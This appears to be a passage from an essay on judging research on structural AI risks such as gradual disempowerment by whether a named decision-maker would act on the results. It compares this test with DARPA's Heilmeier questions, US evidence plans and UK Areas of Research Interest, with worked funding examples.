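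Nobody can say which official would use this theory of civilisations or what she would do with it. Douglas thinks the answer might look obvious in retrospect, as information theory did. But information theory addressed a clear practical problem, how to send messages reliably over noisy channels, and engineers could measure whether a new code reduced errors. It is much less clear how anyone would check a theory of civilisations.

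Douglas also gives reasons for caution. He guesses that people will have to wait for trustworthy advanced AI to solve the problem, in which case money spent on it now may achieve little. He says that trying in advance can't hurt, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that success could be destabilising and lead to a scramble for power.

A commenter under Douglas's list raised a more basic difficulty. The commenter could not form a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that also matched the paper's claims, but acknowledged that they might be missing something. Douglas replied that their disagreement probably came from deeper assumptions that would be hard to sort out in a comment thread.

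One could take this exchange as an argument for the theory. If careful readers can't tell what the claim is, somebody needs to state it more precisely, and no official can commission that work because none knows what to ask for. But the exchange could equally mean that the original idea is confused, in which case building a formal theory on it may only make it look more respectable.

A smaller project could help to tell which. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* has said in an online discussion that a lot depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If they get easier, people with loyal AI representatives might be able to negotiate solutions. Researchers could build a simple model of an arms race between several towns, each with a loyal AI negotiator, and work out when the towns would still fail to agree. They could then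 show it to the commenter and ask which assumption seems wrong.

This project has a modest addressee, the researchers deciding whether to continue with the larger theory. If every version of the model produced the failure only under an absurd assumption, they should stop. If the failure occurred under ordinary assumptions, they would have a better reason to continue, although they still couldn't say which government would eventually use the theory.

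### When many people choose and none of them decides

In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there are plenty of choosers, but a study may not change what any of them does.

Suppose there are 100 local newspapers, and each can save 5 by replacing its reporters with AI. Each replacement makes readers trust local news a little less, which costs each of the 100 papers a small amount. Researchers propose to measure that amount, which they think could be 0.03 or 0.10.

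| Cost to every paper of each replacement | Best choice for one paper alone | Best choice for all 100 together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Replace the reporters (gains 4.97) | Replace the reporters (each gains 2) |
| 0.10 | Replace the reporters (gains 4.90) | Keep the reporters (each would lose 5 by replacing them) |

An editor deciding alone would make the same choice after either result, whatever she expected the other papers to do. The study would therefore fail the test with each of the 100 editors if the researchers interviewed them one by one. Yet the result would show whether the papers would be better off if they agreed to keep their reporters.

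The natural reply is to look for a body that can decide for all the editors. A legislature could subsidise papers that employ reporters, or a trade association could require its members to employ them. If such a body exists, the study passes the test with that body as its addressee. An editor here is in the same position as the carmaker of 1910.

Where no such body exists, research may help to create one. Editors who each privately suspect that AI is driving readers away have little reason to propose an agreement if they think the others disagree. A public study can show them all the same figure and let each know that the others have seen it. That might lead them to call a meeting, even though the study would not have changed what any of them did alone. This is probably the strongest argument for widely publicised research on structural risks, and Dafoe's list of assets includes a shared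 perception of risks and a more cooperative worldview.

But publicity can have the opposite effect. If the study shows that 90 newspapers have replaced their reporters, the remaining ten may decide to hurry and do the same. Even if the editors met and reached an agreement, each newspaper would gain by breaking it. The researchers should at least be able to explain why the editors would expect one another to keep it.

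### When the findings threaten the people in charge

Researchers who apply the addressee test look for people with authority, who are often the least interested in hearing that they have too much of it. A distinction from a 1981 essay by Robert Cox, a Canadian scholar of international relations, helps explain the problem. According to E-International Relations' *IR Theory*, he wrote that problem-solving theory "takes the world as it finds it" and tries to make existing institutions work smoothly. Critical theorists ask where those institutions came from and whether they might be changing. At the benefits agency, a problem-solver would look for ways to reduce wrong refusals, while a critical theorist might ask how the agency came to treat claimants as suspects and who gains from it.

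Cox also wrote that theory is "always for someone and for some purpose". The addressee test requires researchers to name that someone, which is more honest than claiming to serve everybody. But the addressee must have authority over a choice, so problem-solving research passes the test much more easily than critical research.

*Social forces, states, and world orders* (Cox and Sinclair, 1981) calls it "necessary and practical" to divide the social world into separate parts, so Cox did not dismiss problem-solving. Problem-solvers get their strength from this division because, as Lüleci Sula (2023) explains in *Rethinking the Division of Labor in IR*, holding most of the world fixed lets them study one part closely. However, they may overlook changes in the parts they hold fixed.

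Wrongly rejecting research could seriously harm work on gradual disempowerment. An economist can work out how the state should share AI profits if she assumes that citizens can still vote out a government that stops paying them. Kulveit and colleagues question that assumption. Douglas similarly complains that many models take institutions such as property rights for granted, when the question is whether those institutions would last.

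Lüleci Sula rejects a division of labour in which critical theorists only criticise, as they are sometimes accused of doing. Cox said the aims of critical theory were "just as practical" as those of problem-solving, and he limited it to alternatives that could feasibly develop from the existing world. Max Horkheimer, who directed the institute behind the Frankfurt School of German social theorists, set a stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory*, he required a theory to explain what was wrong with society, offer achievable goals for changing it, and "identify the actors to change it". This resembles requiring an addressee, except that the actors could be a movement with no official power.

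The Frankfurt School had trouble meeting that demand. During the rise of fascism, and then in the commercial culture that followed the war, its members came to doubt that any group could transform society. A theorist of gradual disempowerment could likewise end up with a theory that explains in detail why nobody can act on it.

The best reply to Cox is that people other than ministers and company directors also have authority. Courts can strike down a policy, unions can refuse a contract, opposition parties can write a manifesto, and voters can remove a government. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme involved three of these. From 2016 the government used software to demand repayments from people on welfare, often by averaging their annual income over the year, which could make people with irregular work appear to have claimed too much. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who also sat on the tribunal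 for welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against his rulings, but it continued the scheme.

A legal aid service challenged one such debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. It later agreed to repay hundreds of millions of dollars. The Labor Party, then in opposition, promised a royal commission and set one up after winning the 2022 election. A study of how often averaging produced false debts would probably have failed the test with the department as the addressee, but it could have passed with the court or the opposition.

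Unions can act before a practice becomes normal. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how Hollywood studios could use AI in scriptwriting. A union preparing for such negotiations might demand different limits depending on whether studios were using AI for first drafts or only for summaries.

These addressees make the test harder to carry out. Researchers can ask the head of an agency what she would do after each result, but they can't ask a judge how she would rule, so they have to work it out from the law and earlier cases. An opposition party may use only the results that embarrass the government. No single voter decides the outcome, and most voters will never hear of the study. Researchers may also need data from the agency, which has no reason to help someone build a case against it.

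If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these addressees will also get weaker. They expect unions to lose leverage when employers can turn to AI, and protests to lose force when a state can predict and shut down unrest. They also think AI could make the law too complicated for people to follow without help. Research for a union therefore has to arrive while a strike would still hurt the employer. This is a reason to do some critical research soon, even if the people in charge would ignore it.

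### Judging the gradual disempowerment paper

A funder considering a proposal for *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2024 would have had to decide without knowing how much attention the paper would receive. Much of the argument already existed, as Kulveit and colleagues make clear in their review of earlier work. Nick Bostrom had warned in 2002 that evolutionary development could erode people's core values. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had considered in 2018 whether AI could make basic necessities unaffordable. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell had described companies gradually handing control to AI under competitive pressure.

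A sceptical funder could fairly have asked what another paper would add. Kulveit and colleagues added an account of how the economy, culture and the state affect one another. If a healthy state could correct a misaligned economy, it might be enough to make individual AI systems do what their designers intend and leave the rest to ordinary politics. They concluded that this would not be enough, because misalignment in any one of the three tends to make the others worse.

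These two results could have mattered to a funder of AI safety research, who could spend everything on aligning individual systems or move some of the money to work on institutions. On this view, the paper did have a possible addressee, though not one who could reduce the danger directly.

Letting the paper pass with a research funder as its addressee creates two problems. First, almost any study could pass this way, because researchers can always conclude that somebody should pay for more research. The funder should count as an addressee only if it would be willing to spend less on the subject after one result as well as more after the other. Second, people who propose a paper of this type usually know what they are going to argue. There was probably little chance that Kulveit and colleagues would conclude that existing institutions were safe, so their paper was more like a case for a view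 they already held than an experiment.

In the 21 months after publication, other researchers questioned the idea's premises, borrowed its mechanism for the token tax proposal, and asked for a formal definition in work on military AI. Douglas offered to comment on the first ten short project plans people sent him, and recorded receiving seven. All of this is conceptual use, mostly by people already interested in AI risk. The House bill resembles the token tax proposal, but that doesn't show that the bill's sponsors got the idea from either paper.

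A strict funder would have rejected the proposal, probably wrongly. The paper needed six authors and no expensive data, so even a small chance of redirecting research made it a reasonable bet in 2024. Its later reception is only weak evidence of whether the bet was reasonable, because the outcome also depended on chance. The same reasoning would not justify a large, costly programme to measure the share of corporate decisions that come from AI, because a cheap paper could first establish whether anyone knew what to do with the number.

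### Research as a product and as training

Dafoe distinguishes two ways of valuing research. On the product model, a funder pays mainly for written answers to specific questions. This suits applied research with a well-defined problem, such as the search for a COVID-19 vaccine. On the field-building model, the funder pays mainly for how the work benefits researchers and their community. They become more competent, gain authority and contacts, and bring in junior colleagues who may later take important jobs.

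The addressee test uses the product model. If Dafoe is right that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lies outside the product, the test covers only the remaining 20 per cent. He put the product's share higher for technical AI safety research, but still below half.

Both figures are Dafoe's own judgement from 2020, and he gave no calculation for them. He expected the product model to become more appropriate as problems became clearer and required written solutions. In some areas this has happened. AI companies now have to decide what outside evaluators may examine, and the European Commission has rules to enforce, so a good study of audits is probably worth more as a product than it would have been in 2020. Dafoe's estimate may be closer to the truth for gradual disempowerment, where researchers still disagree about what the claim means, so a single percentage for the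 whole field is unlikely to be right for both topics.

Someone could partly check the estimate by comparing people who narrowly won research fellowships with people who narrowly missed them. If the winners later advised governments much more often, whatever their fellowship projects had found, that would support the field-building model, though it would not show that their advice was good.

Even if the 80 per cent figure is correct, it is not a general defence of studies without addressees. Suppose two projects would each provide training worth 80, and one would also give a regulator an answer worth 20. The funder should choose that one. Dafoe similarly says that the best way to build a field may still be to emphasise good research products. The test causes a large loss only if the rejected project would have provided training that the funder can't get from a project that passes.

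The test is most likely to reject research that should be done when no current official is asking about the subject. If funders in 2026 support only studies with named addressees, they may train many experts on audits and almost none on how several governments could jointly control advanced AI. Dafoe concludes from 1946 that such experts have to be ready beforehand, and that the people with power have to trust them enough to include them in discussions.

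Strict use of the test could also make applications less honest. Dafoe notes that researchers already have an incentive to give funders a compelling, concrete story about the value of their work. If funders require a named official, a team with a good foundational project will find an official who is willing to be named. The funder would then learn less about the project than if the team could say that it did not yet know who would use the work.

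## Applying the test by degrees

If a funder makes an exception for foundational work, more applicants will call their work foundational, because the label is easy to apply and can attract money. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2028 R&D Priorities Memorandum* (2026) puts foundational research first among its priority areas and uses the term for both basic and use-inspired inquiry, two of the three cells that Stokes named. A philosopher who wants three years to read about power and write about whatever interests her could apply under the same heading as a mathematician with a precise problem.

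A funder can ask for less than the full addressee test without taking the label on trust. This weaker requirement has three parts:

1. The applicants name a researcher or funder who would take a different next step depending on the result.
2. They say which realistic result would count as failure.
3. They agree a review date, when the money stops unless the funder decides to continue.

The named researcher needs authority only over her own work. The small model of towns with loyal AI negotiators, for example, already has a reader and a way to fail, so it would need only a review date to meet the requirement.

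Concepts can fail too, although people rarely say in advance what would count as failure. A team that wants to define "loss of human influence" could give 20 researchers short descriptions of institutions, such as a bank where AI approves the loans or a town where AI writes the newspaper, and ask which of them have lost human influence. Half the researchers would get the new definition and half would rely on their own judgement. The definition would fail if the researchers who had it agreed with one another no more often than the others did. A definition that passed could still be useless, because the test measures only agreement.

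### What a review date is worth

Suppose a foundational project costs 100 and has a 5 per cent chance of producing an idea worth 1,000. The expected benefit is 50, so a funder who must pay the full cost upfront should refuse.

Now suppose the team can do a first stage for 10 and then face a review. A project with a good idea passes 90 per cent of the time, and one without passes 20 per cent of the time. The chance of passing is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235, so the funder expects to spend 10 + 0.235 × 90, or about 31. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 45. The project is now worth about 14 more than it costs, even though the odds that it contains a good idea are still low.

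The value of the first stage depends on how hard it is for a bad project to pass. If the team picks a comfortable definition of failure and 80 per cent of bad projects get through, a pass raises the chance that the idea is good only from 5 per cent to 5.6 per cent. The second stage would then cost 90 for an expected benefit of 56, so the funder should stop even after a pass. Since the funder would do the same thing after either result, the first stage isn't worth paying for. With these figures, the first stage is worth its cost only if the review catches at least about 64 per cent of the bad projects.

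### Good work it would stop and bad work it would pass

Some work of each of the four kinds that the full test wrongly rejects can meet this requirement. Someone searching for new options can name the researchers who would try them out, and someone writing a critical study of a welfare agency can name a legal scholar who would build on it. Keynes could have named the economists he was writing for.

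The test would still stop some good work, particularly if the funder chooses the wrong result to count as failure. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted Katalin Karikó, a biochemist who had struggled to win grants for her research on messenger RNA. Ten years later she and Drew Weissman reported a way to keep the molecule from provoking a strong immune reaction, which became important to the COVID-19 vaccines. A reviewer in 1995 who asked for a treatment would have ended the project, but one who asked whether cells made the intended protein from her RNA would have had a reason to continue it, because they did. The failure result should therefore concern the next step, since almost every foundational project looks like a failure when judged by its final use.

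Bad work can pass the test when researchers name each other as addressees. Two theorists might each promise to revise a framework in response to the other's, pass every review, and never affect anyone else. A funder could require the addressee to come from outside the team and, by the second review, to work on a different kind of problem. If the first addressee is another theorist, the next might be someone who builds measurements. This rule would be too strict for parts of mathematics, where the only competent reader may be a rival in the same field, but research on AI and institutions ought to interest someone outside its own field.

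Funders could also set aside a fixed share of the budget for projects that meet only the weaker requirement. Those projects would compete with one another, so a team with a good theory would have less reason to recruit an obliging official. Funders would have to judge the right share, partly by how much time they think is left.

### How DARPA, Washington and Whitehall ask about use

Several public bodies already ask researchers or officials how their work will be used before it starts. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions that the American defence research agency asks about every proposed programme. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote them. Applicants have to explain their aim without jargon, describe current practice and its limits, say what is new, and give the risks, cost and time. They also have to answer "Who cares? If you are successful, what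 difference will it make?" and propose mid-term and final "exams".

The exams in the Heilmeier Catechism are close to a failure result with a review date. Its "Who cares?" question is looser than the addressee test, because it covers only success and an applicant can answer it with something as broad as "the navy". DARPA says that some of the most innovative research organisations in the world use the questions, but this shows only that they are popular. In The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*, experts from similar agencies discuss whether to revise the questions, but these are the opinions of people who use them. A proper evaluation would compare programmes chosen using the questions with programmes chosen another way, and an agency that asks them of every proposal has no programmes of the second kind.

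The US Evidence Act of 2018 requires each large federal agency to publish a learning agenda, a plan for what the agency needs to find out. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the agenda must list policy questions, the data and methods that might answer them, the likely obstacles and the steps the agency will take. The agency doesn't have to say who will make which decisions. The White House (2024) nevertheless hoped agencies would favour questions whose answers could inform consequential decisions. In *Learning Agendas*, Newcomer (2022) says a good agenda balances the needs and time horizons of different decision-makers.

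Many agencies left out the connection to a decision. *Blueprints for Learning*, a 2024 Data Foundation analysis, found that all but one of the large agencies had published an agenda, but many hadn't explained how they would answer their questions or use the evidence. Federal evaluation officials were more positive. In *Measuring Progress*, a 2024 Data Foundation survey, they reported that drawing up the agendas had encouraged people to use evaluations, but this is weak evidence because they were describing the success of their own work.

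The rules have since become stricter. OMB's *Section 290* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, tells agencies to choose three to five priority questions, finish the work on them within 12 months and state how they will use the evidence in decisions. Agencies used to write their learning agendas for four years at a time and now update them annually, according to the Data Foundation's *Learning Agenda, Evidence Plans & Annual Evaluation Plans*. Publishing a plan can take much of that year. OMB wanted the first new plans out in February 2026, but the *Environmental Protection Agency Draft Fiscal Year 2027 Evidence Plan* (2026) was still a draft at the end of April.

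Foundational work could still fit within the 12-month limit, because agencies may include an activity that answers one component of a larger question. An official could therefore run a long inquiry as a series of short ones, each with its own review. It is harder to work around the condition that every question must serve a priority of the administration or the head of the agency. This excludes subjects that nobody in charge has thought about and subjects they would prefer to avoid.

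*Presentation on Learning Agendas* (Boland, 2026), prepared for California's Cradle-to-Career education data system, tells officials to ask what standard of evidence they will need "to convince whom". This is a better question than any in the federal rules. Officials who answer it before the study begins are less likely to find out afterwards that the person who controls the budget trusts only randomised trials.

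British government departments publish their research needs as "Areas of Research Interest" and invite researchers to respond, a practice that grew out of a 2015 review by the geneticist Paul Nurse. The Government Office for Science's *Writing and using Areas of Research Interest* (2022) recommends giving each interest a priority level, a short, medium or long timescale, and a proposed action such as a workshop or a commission. An interest need not be a question, and it can be as broad as the department likes. A department can therefore list "the future of work" even if it has no decision to make about it.

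Ten years on, *A review of 'Areas of Research Interest' (ARIs)* (Smithson, Mycock and Buckley, 2026) found no systematic evaluation of whether the lists achieve their aims. The partial evidence is mixed. When two committees of the Welsh parliament tried the idea, they received nearly 90 submissions from 27 universities, mostly from people who had never dealt with the parliament before. But only a few hundred of Britain's more than 50,000 active academic researchers seem to have responded to the UK-level lists, and some departments did not reply to those who did.

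The main weakness of the lists is that few come with funding, although the health department's interests do inform the funding of health research. Boaz and Oliver (2023) drew on 25 interviews with researchers, officials, intermediaries and funders for *How well do the UK government's 'areas of research interest' work*, which is one source for Smithson and colleagues' observation that academics mostly have to find their own funding. They also cite an estimate that up to 80 per cent of the topics may already have substantial evidence that officials haven't used. If that is even roughly right, many departments need somebody to summarise old studies before they commission new ones.

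| Approach | Who would use the result | What would change | What counts as failure | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full addressee test | A person or body with authority | A live choice | Not required | Before the choice closes |
| Weaker requirement | A named researcher or funder | That person's next step | Stated in advance | A review date |
| Heilmeier questions | Whoever cares | The difference success would make | Mid-term and final exams | The applicant's estimate |
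| US evidence plans | The agency | How evidence will inform decisions | Not required | 12 months |
| UK Areas of Research Interest | The department | A proposed action | Not required | Short, medium or long |

All three official schemes take less work than the addressee test because they don't require interviewing a decision-maker about invented results. But they also leave out the most important question in that interview, which is what she would do if the result disappointed her.

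### Fast and slow forecasts

Research that works by changing how people think may take years or decades to show its effects, as Smithson and colleagues point out. AI forecasts now change within months. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's next update shortened its timelines slightly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

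The slow forecast comes from a panel of experts and practised forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of human experts at most non-physical work for no more than five times the cost.

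Some of the 23-year gap comes from the definitions, since AI could transform research long before it outperformed most lawyers and accountants. Recent experience favours the faster forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that practised forecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. One of those leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that general intelligence was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). But eighteen months is a short record, and progress that has been faster than expected could still slow down.

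Short timelines seem to favour studies with an addressee. If AI takes over most research in 2027, the rules that govern it will probably come from people already in office, working on texts that already exist. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. But governments and companies could choose to slow it down, and a study that informed their choice would have an addressee and might change the timeline.

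The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the opposite argument, that in a crisis people act on "the ideas that are lying around". In 1983 Ben Bernanke, then a young economist, argued that bank failures had made the Great Depression worse by cutting off credit. No official's decision depended on his paper at the time. In 2008 Bernanke was running the Federal Reserve during a banking crisis. He had only days to make some of his choices and no time to commission a study of the 1930s.

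Friedman's argument is limited because a crisis can help an idea spread faster, since frightened officials read quickly, but it doesn't help researchers finish the idea sooner. Under the fast forecast, a clear definition that takes six months may be as useful as a study for a regulator, while a general theory that takes ten years is of very little use unless AI can finish it in time.

An invented example shows how the balance between two projects shifts with the forecast. The first is a study that has an addressee, takes one year and is worth 10 if the important choices are still open when it ends. The second is a theory that takes ten years and is worth 30 on the same condition. Suppose that under the fast forecast, the chance that those choices are still open is 50 per cent after one year and 5 per cent after ten. Under the slow forecast, it is 98 per cent after one year and 80 per cent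 after ten.

| | Expected value, fast forecast | Expected value, slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Study with an addressee | 5 | 9.8 |
| Ten-year theory | 1.5 | 24 |

A funder who is unsure which forecast is right should choose the theory unless it puts the chance of the fast forecast above about 80 per cent. The threshold is this high because the theory is assumed to be worth three times as much. If the theory is worth 15, the threshold drops to about 34 per cent. People who disagree over what to fund often argue about timelines, but their real disagreement may be about how much a good theory would be worth.

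### Five studies

Suppose a charitable foundation receives five proposals on structural AI risks, which would cost £4.11 million altogether.

The first team wants £300,000 to run a drill at six banks. It would switch off the AI for a week, measure how many loans the staff could still decide properly, and report in March. A banking regulator must decide by June whether to require every bank to show that it can approve loans for a week without AI. She has drafted the rule with and without this requirement, and says she will impose it if fewer than four of the six banks cope.

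The second team wants £250,000 to compare wage subsidies with online courses for people who have lost their jobs to AI. The labour minister says she will follow the evidence, but she has already announced the courses and signed a contract with a provider, and her draft budget has no money for subsidies.

The third team asks for £60,000 to write and test the definition of lost human influence. The fourth wants £1.5 million to publish an index of the share of corporate decisions that AI makes, for five years. The fifth wants £2 million to spend ten years developing a theory of how institutions come to serve or neglect their members. It could build a first model in 18 months for £100,000.

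| Study | Full test | Weaker requirement | Foundation's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank drill | Passes | Not needed | Fund |
| Subsidies or courses | Fails, because the minister seems committed | Fails, because no researcher's next step depends on it | Reject |
| Definition | Fails | Passes | Fund, with a review after six months |
| Index | Fails | Fails, because no figure would count as failure | Reject for now |
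| Ten-year theory | Fails | First model passes | Fund the first model only |

The foundation commits £460,000. It treats the first two proposals differently because it believes the regulator and doubts the minister, although both gave the same assurance. It could easily be wrong about the minister. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the study would favour subsidies, and that switching to them would then be worth £4 million. The study would pay for itself if she had even a 16 per cent chance of switching. So the foundation should reject it only if it thinks she is very unlikely to change her mind, and a break clause in her contract with the provider might reverse the decision.

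Of the definition and the index, only the definition can fail. The index team says that a high figure would be alarming and a low one reassuring, but it can't name anyone who would act on either, and it would keep publishing whatever the figure was. The team's leader is also the researcher whose next step depends on the definition. If the definition fails, she will give up the index, because her staff could not agree on which decisions to count. If it works, she will redesign the index and look for an official who could use it. The foundation may therefore save £1.5 million by first spending £60,000 on the definition.

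The decision on the theory depends on the forecast. A director who accepts the fast forecast would drop even the first model, because its results would arrive in 2028 and the rest of the theory would come years too late. A director who accepts the slow forecast might start both the model and a search for people who could continue the work. Because they could vote differently even if they agreed on everything else in the proposal, the foundation should write down which forecast it used. The directors will then know which decision to reopen if AI progress has stalled or sped up again by the review date.
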